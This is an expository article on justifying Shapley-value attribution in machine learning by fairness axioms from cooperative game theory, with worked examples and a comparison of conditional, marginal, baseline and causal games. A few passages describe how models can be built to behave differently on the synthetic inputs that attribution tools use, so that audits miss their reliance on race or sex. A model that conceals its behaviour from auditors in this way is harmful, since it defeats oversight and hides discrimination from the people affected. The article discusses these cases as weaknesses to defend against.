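# Justifying attribution measures in machine learning by fairness axioms from economics and social choice

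## What an attribution measure is and what the fairness axioms say

An attribution measure is a rule that splits a machine-learning model's output, or its performance, into one number for each thing that helped produce it. Researchers have proposed dozens of these rules. They defend many of them with a kind of theorem from economics, proving that only one rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms, that resemble requirements of fairness. The rule most often justified this way is the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 in his work on game theory.

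Attribution measures in machine learning assign credit to features, training examples or data owners. Features are a model's inputs. When a bank's model scores a loan application, for example, a feature attribution splits the score among inputs such as income, age and existing debts. Training examples are the data a model learned from, so an attribution might split a spam filter's accuracy among the labelled e-mails in its training set. Data owners are the people or firms who supply data. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retailers who each hold part of the record of what people browse and buy, and who pool their records to train a better advertising model. Crediting individual training examples is the special case of crediting data owners in which each owner supplies one data point.

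An attribution is narrower than an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods that credit features, distinguishes it in particular from a causal effect. An attribution breaks down a number that the model has already produced. Most attribution methods need extra assumptions about how the data arose before they can tell us anything about what would happen if someone intervened to change the applicant's income.

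### Players, coalitions and a taxi

The axioms come from cooperative game theory, a branch of economics that models what each group of people could achieve and leaves out how they bargain. A player is anyone or anything that receives credit. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full set $N$. A game, or value function, is a rule $v$ that gives every coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$, called its worth. If the players are features, $v(S)$ might be the model's prediction using only the features in $S$. If they are training examples, $v(S)$ might be the accuracy of a model trained only on $S$, and researchers then tend to call $v$ the utility function.

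The theory assumes that the empty coalition is worth nothing, $v(\emptyset)=0$, but this is seldom true of models. A classifier with no inputs can still guess at the base rate, which Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, take as the natural worth of the empty set. The mismatch is harmless because one can subtract $v(\emptyset)$ from every coalition's worth without changing the differences between coalitions, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out. The attribution measure then divides the gain over having no inputs.

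Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, describe a game small enough to solve by hand. Three passengers share a taxi, and players 1 and 2 live on the way to player 3's home. The fare for a coalition is 10 if it includes player 3, 7 if it includes player 2 but not player 3, and 3 if player 1 rides alone. A coalition's worth here is the fare it owes, and a player's credit is their share of the fare. The arithmetic is the same for costs and gains.

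Player 2's marginal contribution to a coalition $S$ is the change in worth when she joins it, $v(S\cup\{2\})-v(S)$. She adds 7 when she joins an empty taxi, 4 when the taxi already carries player 1, and nothing when it carries player 3. All three numbers are correct, and an attribution measure has to combine them into a single number for how much of the 10 is due to her.

Two obvious ways of doing that don't collect exactly the fare. The first charges each passenger the amount by which the fare would fall if only that passenger dropped out. These leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 3, which leaves 7 of the fare unpaid. The second charges each passenger the price of a solo ride, which collects 20 for a ride that costs 10.

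### The Shapley value

Shapley's answer is to let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, charge each of them the marginal contribution they make on arrival, and average over all the orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, presents this as the convenient form for calculation. With $n$ players, and with $P_i^{\pi}$ for the set of players who come before player $i$ in the order $\pi$, the formula is

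$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

Three passengers can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Every row adds up to 10, so the averages do too.

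Many papers write the same quantity as a sum over the coalitions $S$ that don't contain player $i$, with a weight $p_s$ that depends only on the size $s$ of the coalition:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}p_{|S|}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),\qquad p_s=\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

The weight looks arbitrary until one counts orders. A given coalition $S$ is exactly the set of players ahead of $i$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders: arrange the members of $S$, then place $i$, then arrange everyone else. For player 2 the weights are 1/3 for the empty taxi, 1/6 for a taxi with player 1 in it, 1/6 for one with player 3, and 1/3 for one with both. Her charge is $\tfrac13\cdot7+\tfrac16\cdot4+0+0=3$, as before. (Other weights give other measures, the semivalues among them.)

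Both formulas need the worth of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each new player. Three passengers form eight coalitions, and twenty features form more than a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about twenty features. Beyond that, people usually estimate by applying the random-order formula to a random sample of orders. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn.

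Splitting the journey into legs shows more quickly why the taxi shares come out at 1, 3 and 6. The first leg costs 3 and all three passengers use it, so each pays 1. The second costs a further 4, which passengers 2 and 3 split equally. The last costs 3, and passenger 3 pays for it alone. The shares are therefore 1, 1 + 2 and 1 + 2 + 3. The economist Pradeep Dubey builds a general justification of the Shapley value on this idea in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value* (2018). He proves that every game is equivalent to some list of facilities, each with a cost and a set of users, and that splitting each facility's cost equally among its users always gives the Shapley value. He reports asking high-school students, fashion designers, actors and politicians how to split such costs, and says they all gave the equal split as obvious.

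That is good evidence about taxis, but weaker evidence about games where nobody can identify the facilities. A typical game needs one facility for every non-empty coalition, which means over a million for twenty features, and some of them will have costs of the opposite sign to the rest. Dubey accepts this and asks only that the story be coherent. But the lay intuition he collected concerns facilities that people can picture, and it's not clear that it also holds for facilities they can't.

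### The four axioms

The better-known justification starts from conditions on the measure. Let $\phi_i(v)$ be the credit that an unknown measure gives to player $i$ in the game $v$.

1. Efficiency: the credits add up to the worth of all players together, $\sum_i \phi_i(v)=v(N)$. Some machine-learning papers call this completeness.
2. Symmetry: if two players $i$ and $j$ add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
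3. Null player: if a player adds nothing to any coalition, that player's credit is zero. Many authors say "dummy" instead.
4. Additivity: if $v+w$ is the game in which each coalition's worth is the sum of its worths in $v$ and $w$, then $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$. With the further demand that multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the credits by it, the axiom becomes linearity.

The first axiom is called efficiency, but the name is misleading. The economist Roberto Serrano notes in his survey *Cooperative Games* (2007) that the condition amounts to economic efficiency only when merging two separate coalitions never reduces their total value. Badly mislabelled training examples break that assumption, since the model might do better without them. Even then, the axiom requires the credits to add up to the performance of the model trained on the full set.

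The null-player axiom rules out equal division, which satisfies the other three axioms. Suppose a fourth person sits in the taxi but gets out as it sets off, adding nothing to the fare. An equal split would still charge that person 2.50.

Additivity requires that if the passengers share a taxi on Monday and again on Tuesday, their shares of the combined bill equal Monday's shares plus Tuesday's. Somebody who thinks Tuesday's bill should make up for a hard Monday has a reason to reject it. Serrano finds less moral content in additivity than in the other three axioms and treats it as a mathematical convenience. People often defend the linear version by imagining a coin toss that decides which of two games the players will face, and requiring that the players' expected credits be the same whether calculated before or after the toss. The axiom is also useful in machine learning for a reason unrelated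 to justice. A model's accuracy on a test set is an average over the test examples, so linearity lets one compute credits for each example separately and average them.

Marginal contributions appear in the null-player axiom and in the condition under which the symmetry axiom applies, but no axiom requires averaging them. Serrano calls it especially surprising that the axioms yield a measure built entirely from marginal contributions.

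### Why only one measure fits

The proof splits a game into a sum of games simple enough that the first three axioms determine each player's credit. By additivity, a player's credit in the original game is the sum of that player's credits in the simple games.

The pieces are unanimity games. For a non-empty coalition $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ is worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$ and 0 to every other. Any game $v$ is a sum of these with suitable multipliers,

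$$v=\sum_{T\neq\emptyset}c_T\,u_T,$$

and one finds the multipliers by working up from the smallest coalitions. For a single player, $c_{\{i\}}=v(\{i\})$. For a larger coalition, $c_T$ is whatever part of $v(T)$ the smaller coalitions inside $T$ have not already accounted for:

$$c_T=v(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T,\;R\neq\emptyset}c_R.$$

This procedure never gets stuck and never offers a choice, so every game has exactly one such decomposition. The taxi's is

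$$v=3u_{1}+7u_{2}+10u_{3}-3u_{12}-3u_{13}-7u_{23}+3u_{123}.$$

The first three terms are the solo fares. The negative terms are what each pair saves by riding together, and the last term adds back the part of the saving that was subtracted twice.

In a single piece, $c_T u_T$, a player outside $T$ never changes any coalition's worth, so that player gets zero credit by the null-player axiom. Any two players in $T$ are interchangeable, because a coalition that lacks either of them is worth nothing, so they get equal credit by symmetry. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to $c_T$. The only division that satisfies all three axioms therefore gives each member of $T$ a credit of $c_T/|T|$.

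By additivity, a player's credit in $v$ is the sum of that player's credits in the pieces:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

For player 1 in the taxi this is $3-\tfrac32-\tfrac32+1=1$. For player 2 it is $7-\tfrac32-\tfrac72+1=3$, and for player 3 it is $10-\tfrac32-\tfrac72+1=6$.

The argument so far shows that at most one measure satisfies the axioms, so we still need to check that the average over arrival orders satisfies them. In each order the marginal contributions telescope to $v(N)$, so the averages also sum to $v(N)$, which gives efficiency. A player who adds nothing to any coalition contributes zero in every order, so its average is zero. Swapping two interchangeable players in an order swaps their marginal contributions, so their averages over all orders are equal. The marginal contributions in $v+w$ are the sums of those in $v$ and in $w$, so the averages add too.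 All four axioms hold, so the average over orders must be the measure that the decomposition picked out. Dubey's proof for facilities works the same way, with the legs of the journey in place of unanimity games. Passengers who don't use a leg are null players in it, and those who do are interchangeable.

The proof needs the measure to satisfy the axioms even on games that nobody plays, such as $-7u_{23}$, a refund payable to players 2 and 3 only if both turn up. A critic can fairly object that a view about taxi fares shouldn't commit anyone to a view about such games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) partly answers this objection by showing that the axioms need only hold on games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of $v$, which are copies of $v$ in which only some of the players count. These games are all made from the taxi's own fares. The theorem therefore doesn't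 depend on exotic games, though it still requires additivity among the games built from subgames, which a critic may not accept.

### Where the axioms came from

The economist Alvin Roth, in his *Introduction to the Shapley Value*, describes Shapley's 1953 proposal as a way to put a number on the value of playing a game at all. Shapley was not asking how to divide a bill. His list had three axioms because he folded the null-player condition into efficiency, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* still gives the list in that form. Later authors found quite different lists that lead to the same measure.

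Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, uses a similar approach. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow listed conditions for a reasonable voting rule and proved that no rule meets them all when there are three or more options. Shapley's conditions are met by exactly one method of division. Both arguments are normative, because they start with principles and work out what follows from them. Serrano contrasts this with the core, the set of divisions that give no coalition less than it could get alone. The core began as a prediction of what people would agree to if they were free to form groups, and economists found axioms for it only much later.

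Voting power was an early application. Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the measure to it in a 1954 paper, which is reprinted in *The Shapley Value*, a volume of essays in Shapley's honour. A party's value depends on what it can change, which is often far from its size. Serrano works through several parliaments of 100 seats where 51 votes carry a motion, and a winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing one 0. In one, a party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it arrives third or fourth out of six, so its value is 1/3, roughly its share of the seats, and each small party gets 2/15. In another, two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each. The large parties get 0.3 each. The one-seat parties get 0.1 each, ten times their share of the seats, because a large party needs three of them to win without the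 other large party.

The Shapley value also doesn't track market prices. In an example from Shapley, each trader owns either a right-hand or a left-hand glove, and a pair is worth one dollar but a single glove is worth nothing. With two right gloves and one left, competition would drive the price of a right glove to zero. The Shapley value gives each owner of a right glove about 17 cents and the owner of the left glove about 67 cents. Shapley describes the value as giving some credit for the bargaining power of the side with more traders. People can disagree about whether that is fairer than the market price, and the axioms help make the disagreement precise.

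### Fair to whom

In this literature, "fair" describes how credit is divided among the players in a single game. Players who contribute equally get equal credit, and players who contribute nothing get none. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* describes the null-player axiom as a fairness requirement in this sense and symmetry as anonymity. Dubey uses "non-discrimination" for the principle that identical users of a facility pay the same.

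Fairness has a different meaning in the study of algorithmic discrimination, where it concerns how a model treats groups of people. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues set out the three usual criteria. Independence requires a model to give favourable decisions to, say, men and women at the same rate. Separation requires the true positive and false positive rates to be the same across groups. Sufficiency requires a given prediction to be equally reliable for each group. In general, no model can meet all three criteria at once.

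A model can discriminate against people even when the attribution of its scores satisfies the fairness axioms. If a lending model heavily lowers women's scores because they are women, a correct Shapley attribution will give gender a large share of the credit for the score and satisfy all four axioms. The score is divided fairly among the features, if fairness to features means anything, but the model is no less discriminatory. An appendix to *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) warns against confusing these two kinds of fairness.

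One can still use the Shapley value to study discrimination by making a measure of discrimination the quantity to divide. The same paper's method, FairShap, credits training examples with what they add to a measure of group fairness. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues divide the gap between two groups among the features. Using a standard set of US census records to predict income, they find that age and weekly hours worked penalize women, while marital status penalizes men. Both methods address group fairness through the choice of $v$. The axioms are unchanged and would apply equally to a measure of profit.

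It also matters whether the players can have claims to a share, as a retailer who supplies data can but a pixel can't. For data owners, the axioms are claims about what people owe one another and can be debated as such. For features, the axioms have to be justified by what the reader of the attribution needs. That reader should not be led to think that a feature that changes nothing is important, or that two features with the same effect differ in importance. These requirements are sensible, but they concern accurate reporting, so calling them "fair" does not justify them.

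### What the uniqueness theorem proves

The theorem is that if a measure assigns credits in every game on a fixed set of players and satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity, then it is the Shapley value. Anyone who finds the resulting credits unacceptable therefore has to name the axiom they reject or explain what is wrong with the game. Authors sometimes make this dependence on the axioms explicit. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024), which extends the value from single inputs to their interactions, presents its measure as the only possible fair one provided that we accept the conditions, and puts "fair" in quotation marks.

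The game is the easier premise to overlook. Fryer and colleagues stress that the Shapley value is unique only once someone has chosen a value function, and that it varies greatly with that choice. In the taxi example, suppose player 3 was going home by taxi that night whatever the others did. A coalition without player 3 then adds nothing to the bill, since the taxi passes their homes anyway, and a coalition with player 3 costs 10. Players 1 and 2 are null players in this game, so under the same four axioms the three players pay 0, 0 and 10 instead of 1, 3 and 6 for the same ride.

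The axioms give no reason to prefer one of these games to the other. The choice depends on the passengers, such as whether player 3 would really have gone alone and whether that should count. In the first version, the meter gives a fare for every combination of passengers, but a lending model requires an income in every application, so someone has to decide what its score would be for an applicant whose income is missing.

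## Turning a model's prediction into a game

Several rules can define what a lending model would output for an applicant when some of her features are missing, and each rule turns the model into a different game. Sarpong and Commey say the choice of rule is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

### Five ways to leave a feature out

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input to explain, and $x_S$ the values of $x$ on the features in a coalition $S$. Let $\bar S$ be the absent features and $X$ an input drawn at random from the population.

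One approach is to train a new model $f_S$ for each coalition $S$, using only the features in $S$, and set $v(S)=f_S(x_S)$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) traces this approach to early work on linear regression, which divided up the model's goodness of fit, and to a 2009 paper that applied it to single predictions. The bank uses only one of these models, so the credits reflect the training procedure as much as that model.

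The other approaches keep $f$ as it is and fill in the absent features. The conditional game averages the output over people who share the applicant's known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S].$$

The marginal game draws the absent features from the whole population, whatever the known values are. Many papers call it interventional, because it sets the features in $S$ by hand:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

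The baseline game takes the absent features from one fixed reference input $x'$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S}).$$

The causal game uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator, which stands for forcing some variables to take given values and letting the consequences follow:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(X_S=x_S)].$$

Suppose the applicant is a surgeon and her income is absent. The conditional game averages the model's predictions over surgeons' incomes. The marginal game averages over everybody's incomes, so it also evaluates the model on surgeons who earn the minimum wage. A baseline game might insert the median income. The causal game uses the incomes people would have if an intervention made them surgeons. Those could be lower than actual surgeons' incomes if part of that income comes from rich families who also paid for medical school.

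The conditional and marginal games agree in general only when the features are independent of one another. In that case, both games give feature $i$ of a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ the credit $\beta_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$. Real features are rarely independent, and it isn't always obvious which game a piece of software uses. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP, the best-known Shapley method for features, with the conditional expectation. But their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, fills in absent features as if they were independent of the present ones, so it estimates the marginal game, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020).

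Even the marginal game has two versions. One draws the absent features together from real records, and the other draws each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies two binary features that are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The average output is 0.5 when the features are drawn together, which leaves 0.5 to divide between them, and 0.25 when they are drawn separately, which leaves 0.75.

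### Axioms for the game and axioms for the model

A feature the model doesn't use can get nonzero credit even when the attribution method satisfies the null-player axiom, as Sundararajan and Najmi show with a very small example. Most readers of an attribution will take the axiom to rule this out.

Their model is $f(x,y)=y^2$, which ignores $x$. Almost all inputs in the population are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, with an occasional (5, 5). The average output is close to 2.5 and the output for (5, 5) is 25, so there is about 22.5 to divide between $x$ and $y$. Since $x=5$ occurs only when $y=5$, $x$ alone is worth 25 in the conditional game. The table compares this with the marginal game and with a baseline of (1, 1).

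| Game | Worth of neither | Worth of $x$ | Worth of $y$ | Worth of both | Credit to $x$ | Credit to $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Marginal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 24 |

Every axiom holds in the first row. In the conditional game, $x$ is not a null player, and symmetry requires it to get as much as $y$. Shapley's theorem applies to $v$, and $x$ is a null player only in $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that earlier uniqueness proofs for the conditional game are correct, but they object that the axioms have no natural interpretation there, because people want guarantees about the model.

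The same thing happened with a linear model trained on real data to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten features. The fitting method, the lasso, sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and it kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional game still gave credit to the seven unused features, while the baseline game gave them none.

That result comes partly from estimating the conditional expectation by averaging over patients in the data who match on the features in $S$. Measurements such as blood pressure seldom match exactly. If every value is unique to one patient, learning any single feature narrows the data to that patient, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit, and averaging over orders splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made sex and body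 mass index receive identical credit. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the credits then depend on how close a match must be, and they found no principled way to choose this. A better estimator would remove the equal splits, but unused features would still get credit for their real correlation with used ones, as in the $y^2$ example.

### The case for crediting an unused feature

Some people want to give credit to features the model doesn't use. Suppose a lender leaves race out of its model but keeps the postcode, in a city where the postcode largely reveals race. The marginal game gives race no credit, because changing it doesn't affect the model's score, but the conditional game does give it credit, because knowing an applicant's race changes the expected score. Kumar and colleagues connect this to Adler and co-authors' view that one can estimate how much information a feature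 carries by trying to predict it from the others. On that view, crediting an unused feature can expose a proxy for it, as in redlining, where lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same audit but draw the opposite lesson. The auditor requires that the model not use race, and it doesn't, but the attribution suggests that it does. Merrick and Taly, whom Kumar and colleagues cite in support of this view, call it paradoxical to credit a feature the model doesn't use.

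The disagreement mostly goes away once the auditor says what they want to know. The marginal game is the right one for checking whether the formula uses race, and the conditional game is misleading for that purpose. But the marginal game is useless for checking whether scores track race. The conditional credits are also weaker evidence than the proxy argument suggests. In the $y^2$ example, the used feature and the unused one both get 11.25, so an auditor who sees credit for race can't tell whether the lender used it directly or through a proxy. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models made of decision trees, estimates conditional expectations from the trees themselves. The trees hold no information about features outside the model, so TreeSHAP can't credit those features or detect this kind of proxy.

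### Impossible inputs

The marginal and baseline games avoid the problem with unused features by mixing values from different people, but the mixtures may be impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. To calculate the worth of the first two features without the third for the input (2, 3, 6), the marginal game evaluates the model at points such as (2, 3, −0.4). The training data contained nothing like these points, so the model's output there depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate.

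Suppose we compare the model in the $y^2$ example with a second model that outputs 25 whenever $x=5$ and $y^2$ otherwise. The two models agree on all three inputs that ever occur, so no test on real data could distinguish them. But the second also outputs 25 at the impossible inputs (5, 1) and (5, 2), which makes $x$ alone worth 25 in the marginal game and raises its credit from 0 to 11.25. Someone who thinks a model is its formula will say the attributions should differ because the models do, while someone who cares only about the scores people receive will call the difference an artifact of the marginal game.

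It also allows deliberate deception. In 2020 Slack and co-authors built models that discriminated against real applicants but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) reports that these models relied solely on a sensitive feature such as race for real people, while the attributions gave that feature no credit. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two games a catch-22, and take it as one reason to doubt that Shapley values are suitable for measuring feature importance at all.

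### Choosing the baseline

A fixed baseline makes the comparison explicit, which Sundararajan and Najmi count as an advantage, but it can still produce impossible inputs. For someone refused a loan, the baseline can match the applicant on everything she can't change, such as her age. Those features then get no credit, and the attribution covers only what she could act on. However, somebody has to choose the baseline, and the reader has to keep it in mind.

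The choice can change both the size and the sign of the credits. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features whose averages are all zero. If missing features are averaged over, leaving out any one makes the expected output zero, so only the full coalition has a nonzero value and every feature gets an equal share. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. If missing features are instead set to a baseline of 1, the output with no features present is also 1, so the credits must sum to zero, and they become 4.95 and −4.95. Only the baseline credits show that one feature pushed the output up tenfold and the other pulled it back down.

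Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a uniqueness theorem for baseline Shapley, which is the Shapley value of the baseline game. They state the axioms for $f$ instead of $v$, so the null-player axiom does concern features the model doesn't use. Because features can take many values, the usual axioms no longer determine a single measure, so Sundararajan and Najmi add two more. Affine scale invariance requires, for example, that temperature get the same credit in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its credit. Replacing demand monotonicity with a different axiom leads to integrated gradients, a measure for continuous inputs. The theorem closes the gap between the model and the game, but it takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't determine whether the bank should use the median applicant or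 the last one it approved.

### Who counts as a player

People who agree on how to treat absent features can still disagree about which features to list. Suppose a fraud model outputs 12 when two warning signs, A and B, are both present, and 0 otherwise. The signs are rare and unrelated to each other, so the average output is close to zero and neither sign alone raises the expected output much. For a transaction with both signs, each is credited with about 6.

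Adding a third sign, C, that exactly copies B changes the credits. C might be the same address field stored in a second database. In the conditional game, a coalition is worth 12 if it contains A and at least one of B and C, and nothing otherwise. A completes the warning whenever it arrives second or third, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so it gets 8. B completes it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so each gets 2. A and B had 6 each before C was added. A now looks four times as important as B, although the transaction, the score and sign A have not changed. Kumar and colleagues, who derive the general formulas, note that B's old credit equals neither its new credit nor the sum of B's and C's new credits.

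The axioms permit all of this, and symmetry requires B and C to receive equal values. C is redundant but not a null player, because it can stand in for B. Adding a null player, one that contributes nothing, would leave every other player's Shapley value unchanged, and *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) includes a short proof of this.

The baseline game sets absent signs to zero, and its credits depend on how the model uses C, the copy. If the model ignores C, the credits are 6, 6 and 0. If it needs only one of the two copies, they are 8, 2 and 2. If it needs both, they are 4, 4 and 4. All three models give the same score on every transaction that can occur.

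Frye and co-authors proposed using causal knowledge to deal with copies. If C is merely a consequence of B, their method averages only over the orders in which B comes before C, so C gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues write that A and B also return to their original credits, but weighting the three remaining orders equally gives A 8 and B 4 instead. The proposal also gives up symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues object that its results are sensitive to how much someone knows about the causes.

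The list of players also explains another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, in which they report that the conditional game violates linearity. For the model $y^2$, with $y$ as the only player, $y$ gets a credit of 22.5. For the model $x$, with $x$ as the only player, $y$ gets nothing. For the sum $y^2+x$, with both as players, $y$ gets 13.25 instead of 22.5. If both are players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 in the first model and 2 in the second, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires. The violation therefore comes from changing the players between models. This is still a practical problem for ensembles of decision trees, where each tree uses its own selection of features, and Sundararajan and Najmi saw large violations with only two small trees.

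### Axioms for the game itself

If the axioms do not determine the game, one response is to write axioms for the game too. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) does this for a value function that depends on the model $f$, the input, a baseline $x'$ and the data density $p$, which measures how common each input is. Several of its axioms are versions of the familiar ones. For instance, if a feature affects neither $f$ nor $p$, adding it to a coalition must not change the coalition's worth.

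The new axiom is robustness. Take two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ whose difference, multiplied by the density, is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. They may differ a lot where data are rare, but only a little where data are common. The axiom requires every coalition's worth to differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ between the two models. The baseline game fails, since it may evaluate the model at an input that never occurs. The conditional game fails as well, which is more surprising. Its formula divides by the probability of the known values, and when these are rare, the division magnifies small differences. Exactly one value function satisfies all the axioms:

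$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}).$$

Yeh and colleagues tested Joint Baseline Shapley, the Shapley value of this game, on a neural network that predicts income from census records. To hide the network's dependence on sex, they retrained it to behave differently only where real records are scarce. The credit for sex fell considerably in the conditional, marginal and baseline games but hardly changed under Joint Baseline Shapley.

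Taufiq and colleagues reply that the measure explains the wrong function, because it divides up $f\cdot p$, the output multiplied by the density. A feature can affect this product without affecting $f$, or the reverse. In their counterexample, the features are two independent standard normal variables and the model is $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2-x_2^2/2)$, so the $x_1$ terms cancel in the product, which is proportional to $\exp(-x_2^2/2)$. The measure therefore gives all the credit to $x_2$ and none to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses.

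That seems decisive against using the measure to explain a model's output. The $y^2$ example has the same problem. From the baseline (1, 1) to the input (5, 5), the output rises from 1 to 25, but (5, 5) is so rare that its output times its probability is almost zero, compared with 0.5 for the baseline, so the credits add up to about −0.5. The uniqueness proof is fine, but the axioms require a rare input to be worth little, and people often ask for an explanation because an input is unusual.

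Taufiq and colleagues propose restricting the game to a region $\mathcal Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(X_S=x_S),\,X\in\mathcal Z].$$

One approach sets the known features by hand, fills in the rest, and discards any result outside $\mathcal Z$. This blocks the manipulation because the model's behaviour outside $\mathcal Z$ no longer counts, but it can bring back credit for unused features. In the $y^2$ example, fixing $x=5$ and discarding the impossible inputs leaves only $(5, 5)$. The unused feature $x$ is therefore again worth 25 alone and again gets a credit of 11.25.

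### Causal games

The conditional game goes wrong when features cause one another, because fixing one feature also changes the distribution of its causes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. Age affects education, and both affect seniority. To find the worth of education alone, the marginal game gives the employee a degree and draws age and seniority from the whole workforce, as if a degree had no effect on seniority. The conditional game draws them from people with degrees, which changes the distribution of ages even though getting a degree doesn't affect age. The causal game draws age from the whole workforce and lets seniority respond to the degree.

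There is also a causal argument for the marginal game. Janzing and co-authors distinguish the facts about a person from the entries on the form that the model receives. The dispute is over which of these to intervene on. Overwriting the education entry doesn't change the seniority entry, even if education affects a person's seniority. Intervening on the form therefore gives exactly the marginal game, which is why Taufiq and colleagues treat it as a special case of the causal game.

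A game defined by intervening on the person can give credit to causes that the model doesn't use. Suppose a salary model uses only seniority. Its average output is 30,000, a degree alone raises the expected output to 40,000 by leading to promotions, and the employee's actual seniority gives 50,000. Once seniority is fixed, the degree adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives education 5,000 and seniority 15,000. Education is a null player in the model's formula, but someone deciding whether to take a degree would want to know about the 5,000.

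A further choice is whether to explain the model or the outcome it predicts. The do-Shapley value, which Jung and co-authors introduced in 2022, uses $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_S=x_S)]$, where $Y$ can be the real outcome. Any feature that doesn't cause $Y$, directly or indirectly, gets zero credit. Replacing $Y$ with the model's output can change the attributions a great deal. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example with a suppressor, a variable that has no bearing on the outcome but helps the model correct another feature. When the target is the model's output, the suppressor gets negative credit, which the paper calls false. That credit is false as a statement about the outcome, but it may well be right about a model that uses the suppressor.

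All of this depends on knowing which features cause which. Parafita and colleagues assume a known causal graph and say that their results are sensitive to mistakes in it. Their practical contribution is to train a single model of the whole causal system and simulate every intervention from it, whereas earlier work needed a separate formula, with its own fitted models, for each coalition's worth. They also save computation by identifying coalitions that must have equal worth, such as seniority alone and seniority with education in the example above.

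Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) extend the second idea in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*. They group coalitions with equal worth and compute exact credits in time proportional to the number of groups, which ranges from the number of features $d$ to $2^d$, depending on the graph. Hidden common causes sometimes prevent the data from determining the worths. To test for this, they need to check only the $d$ interventions on single features, instead of all $2^d$ coalitions. Their method still needs the causal graph as an input.

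### Games with random worths

A language model accepts prompts of any length, so one can leave out a sentence by deleting it, and even an empty prompt is a valid input. But these models usually sample their answers at random, so the same coalition can have a different worth each time the model runs.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) work out in *llmSHAP* which axioms still hold. In their experiments, the players are the symptoms in a prompt that asks for a likely diagnosis. A coalition's worth is the similarity between the model's answer to the prompt with only that coalition's symptoms and its answer to the full prompt. They measure this similarity by using a second model to turn each answer into a vector.

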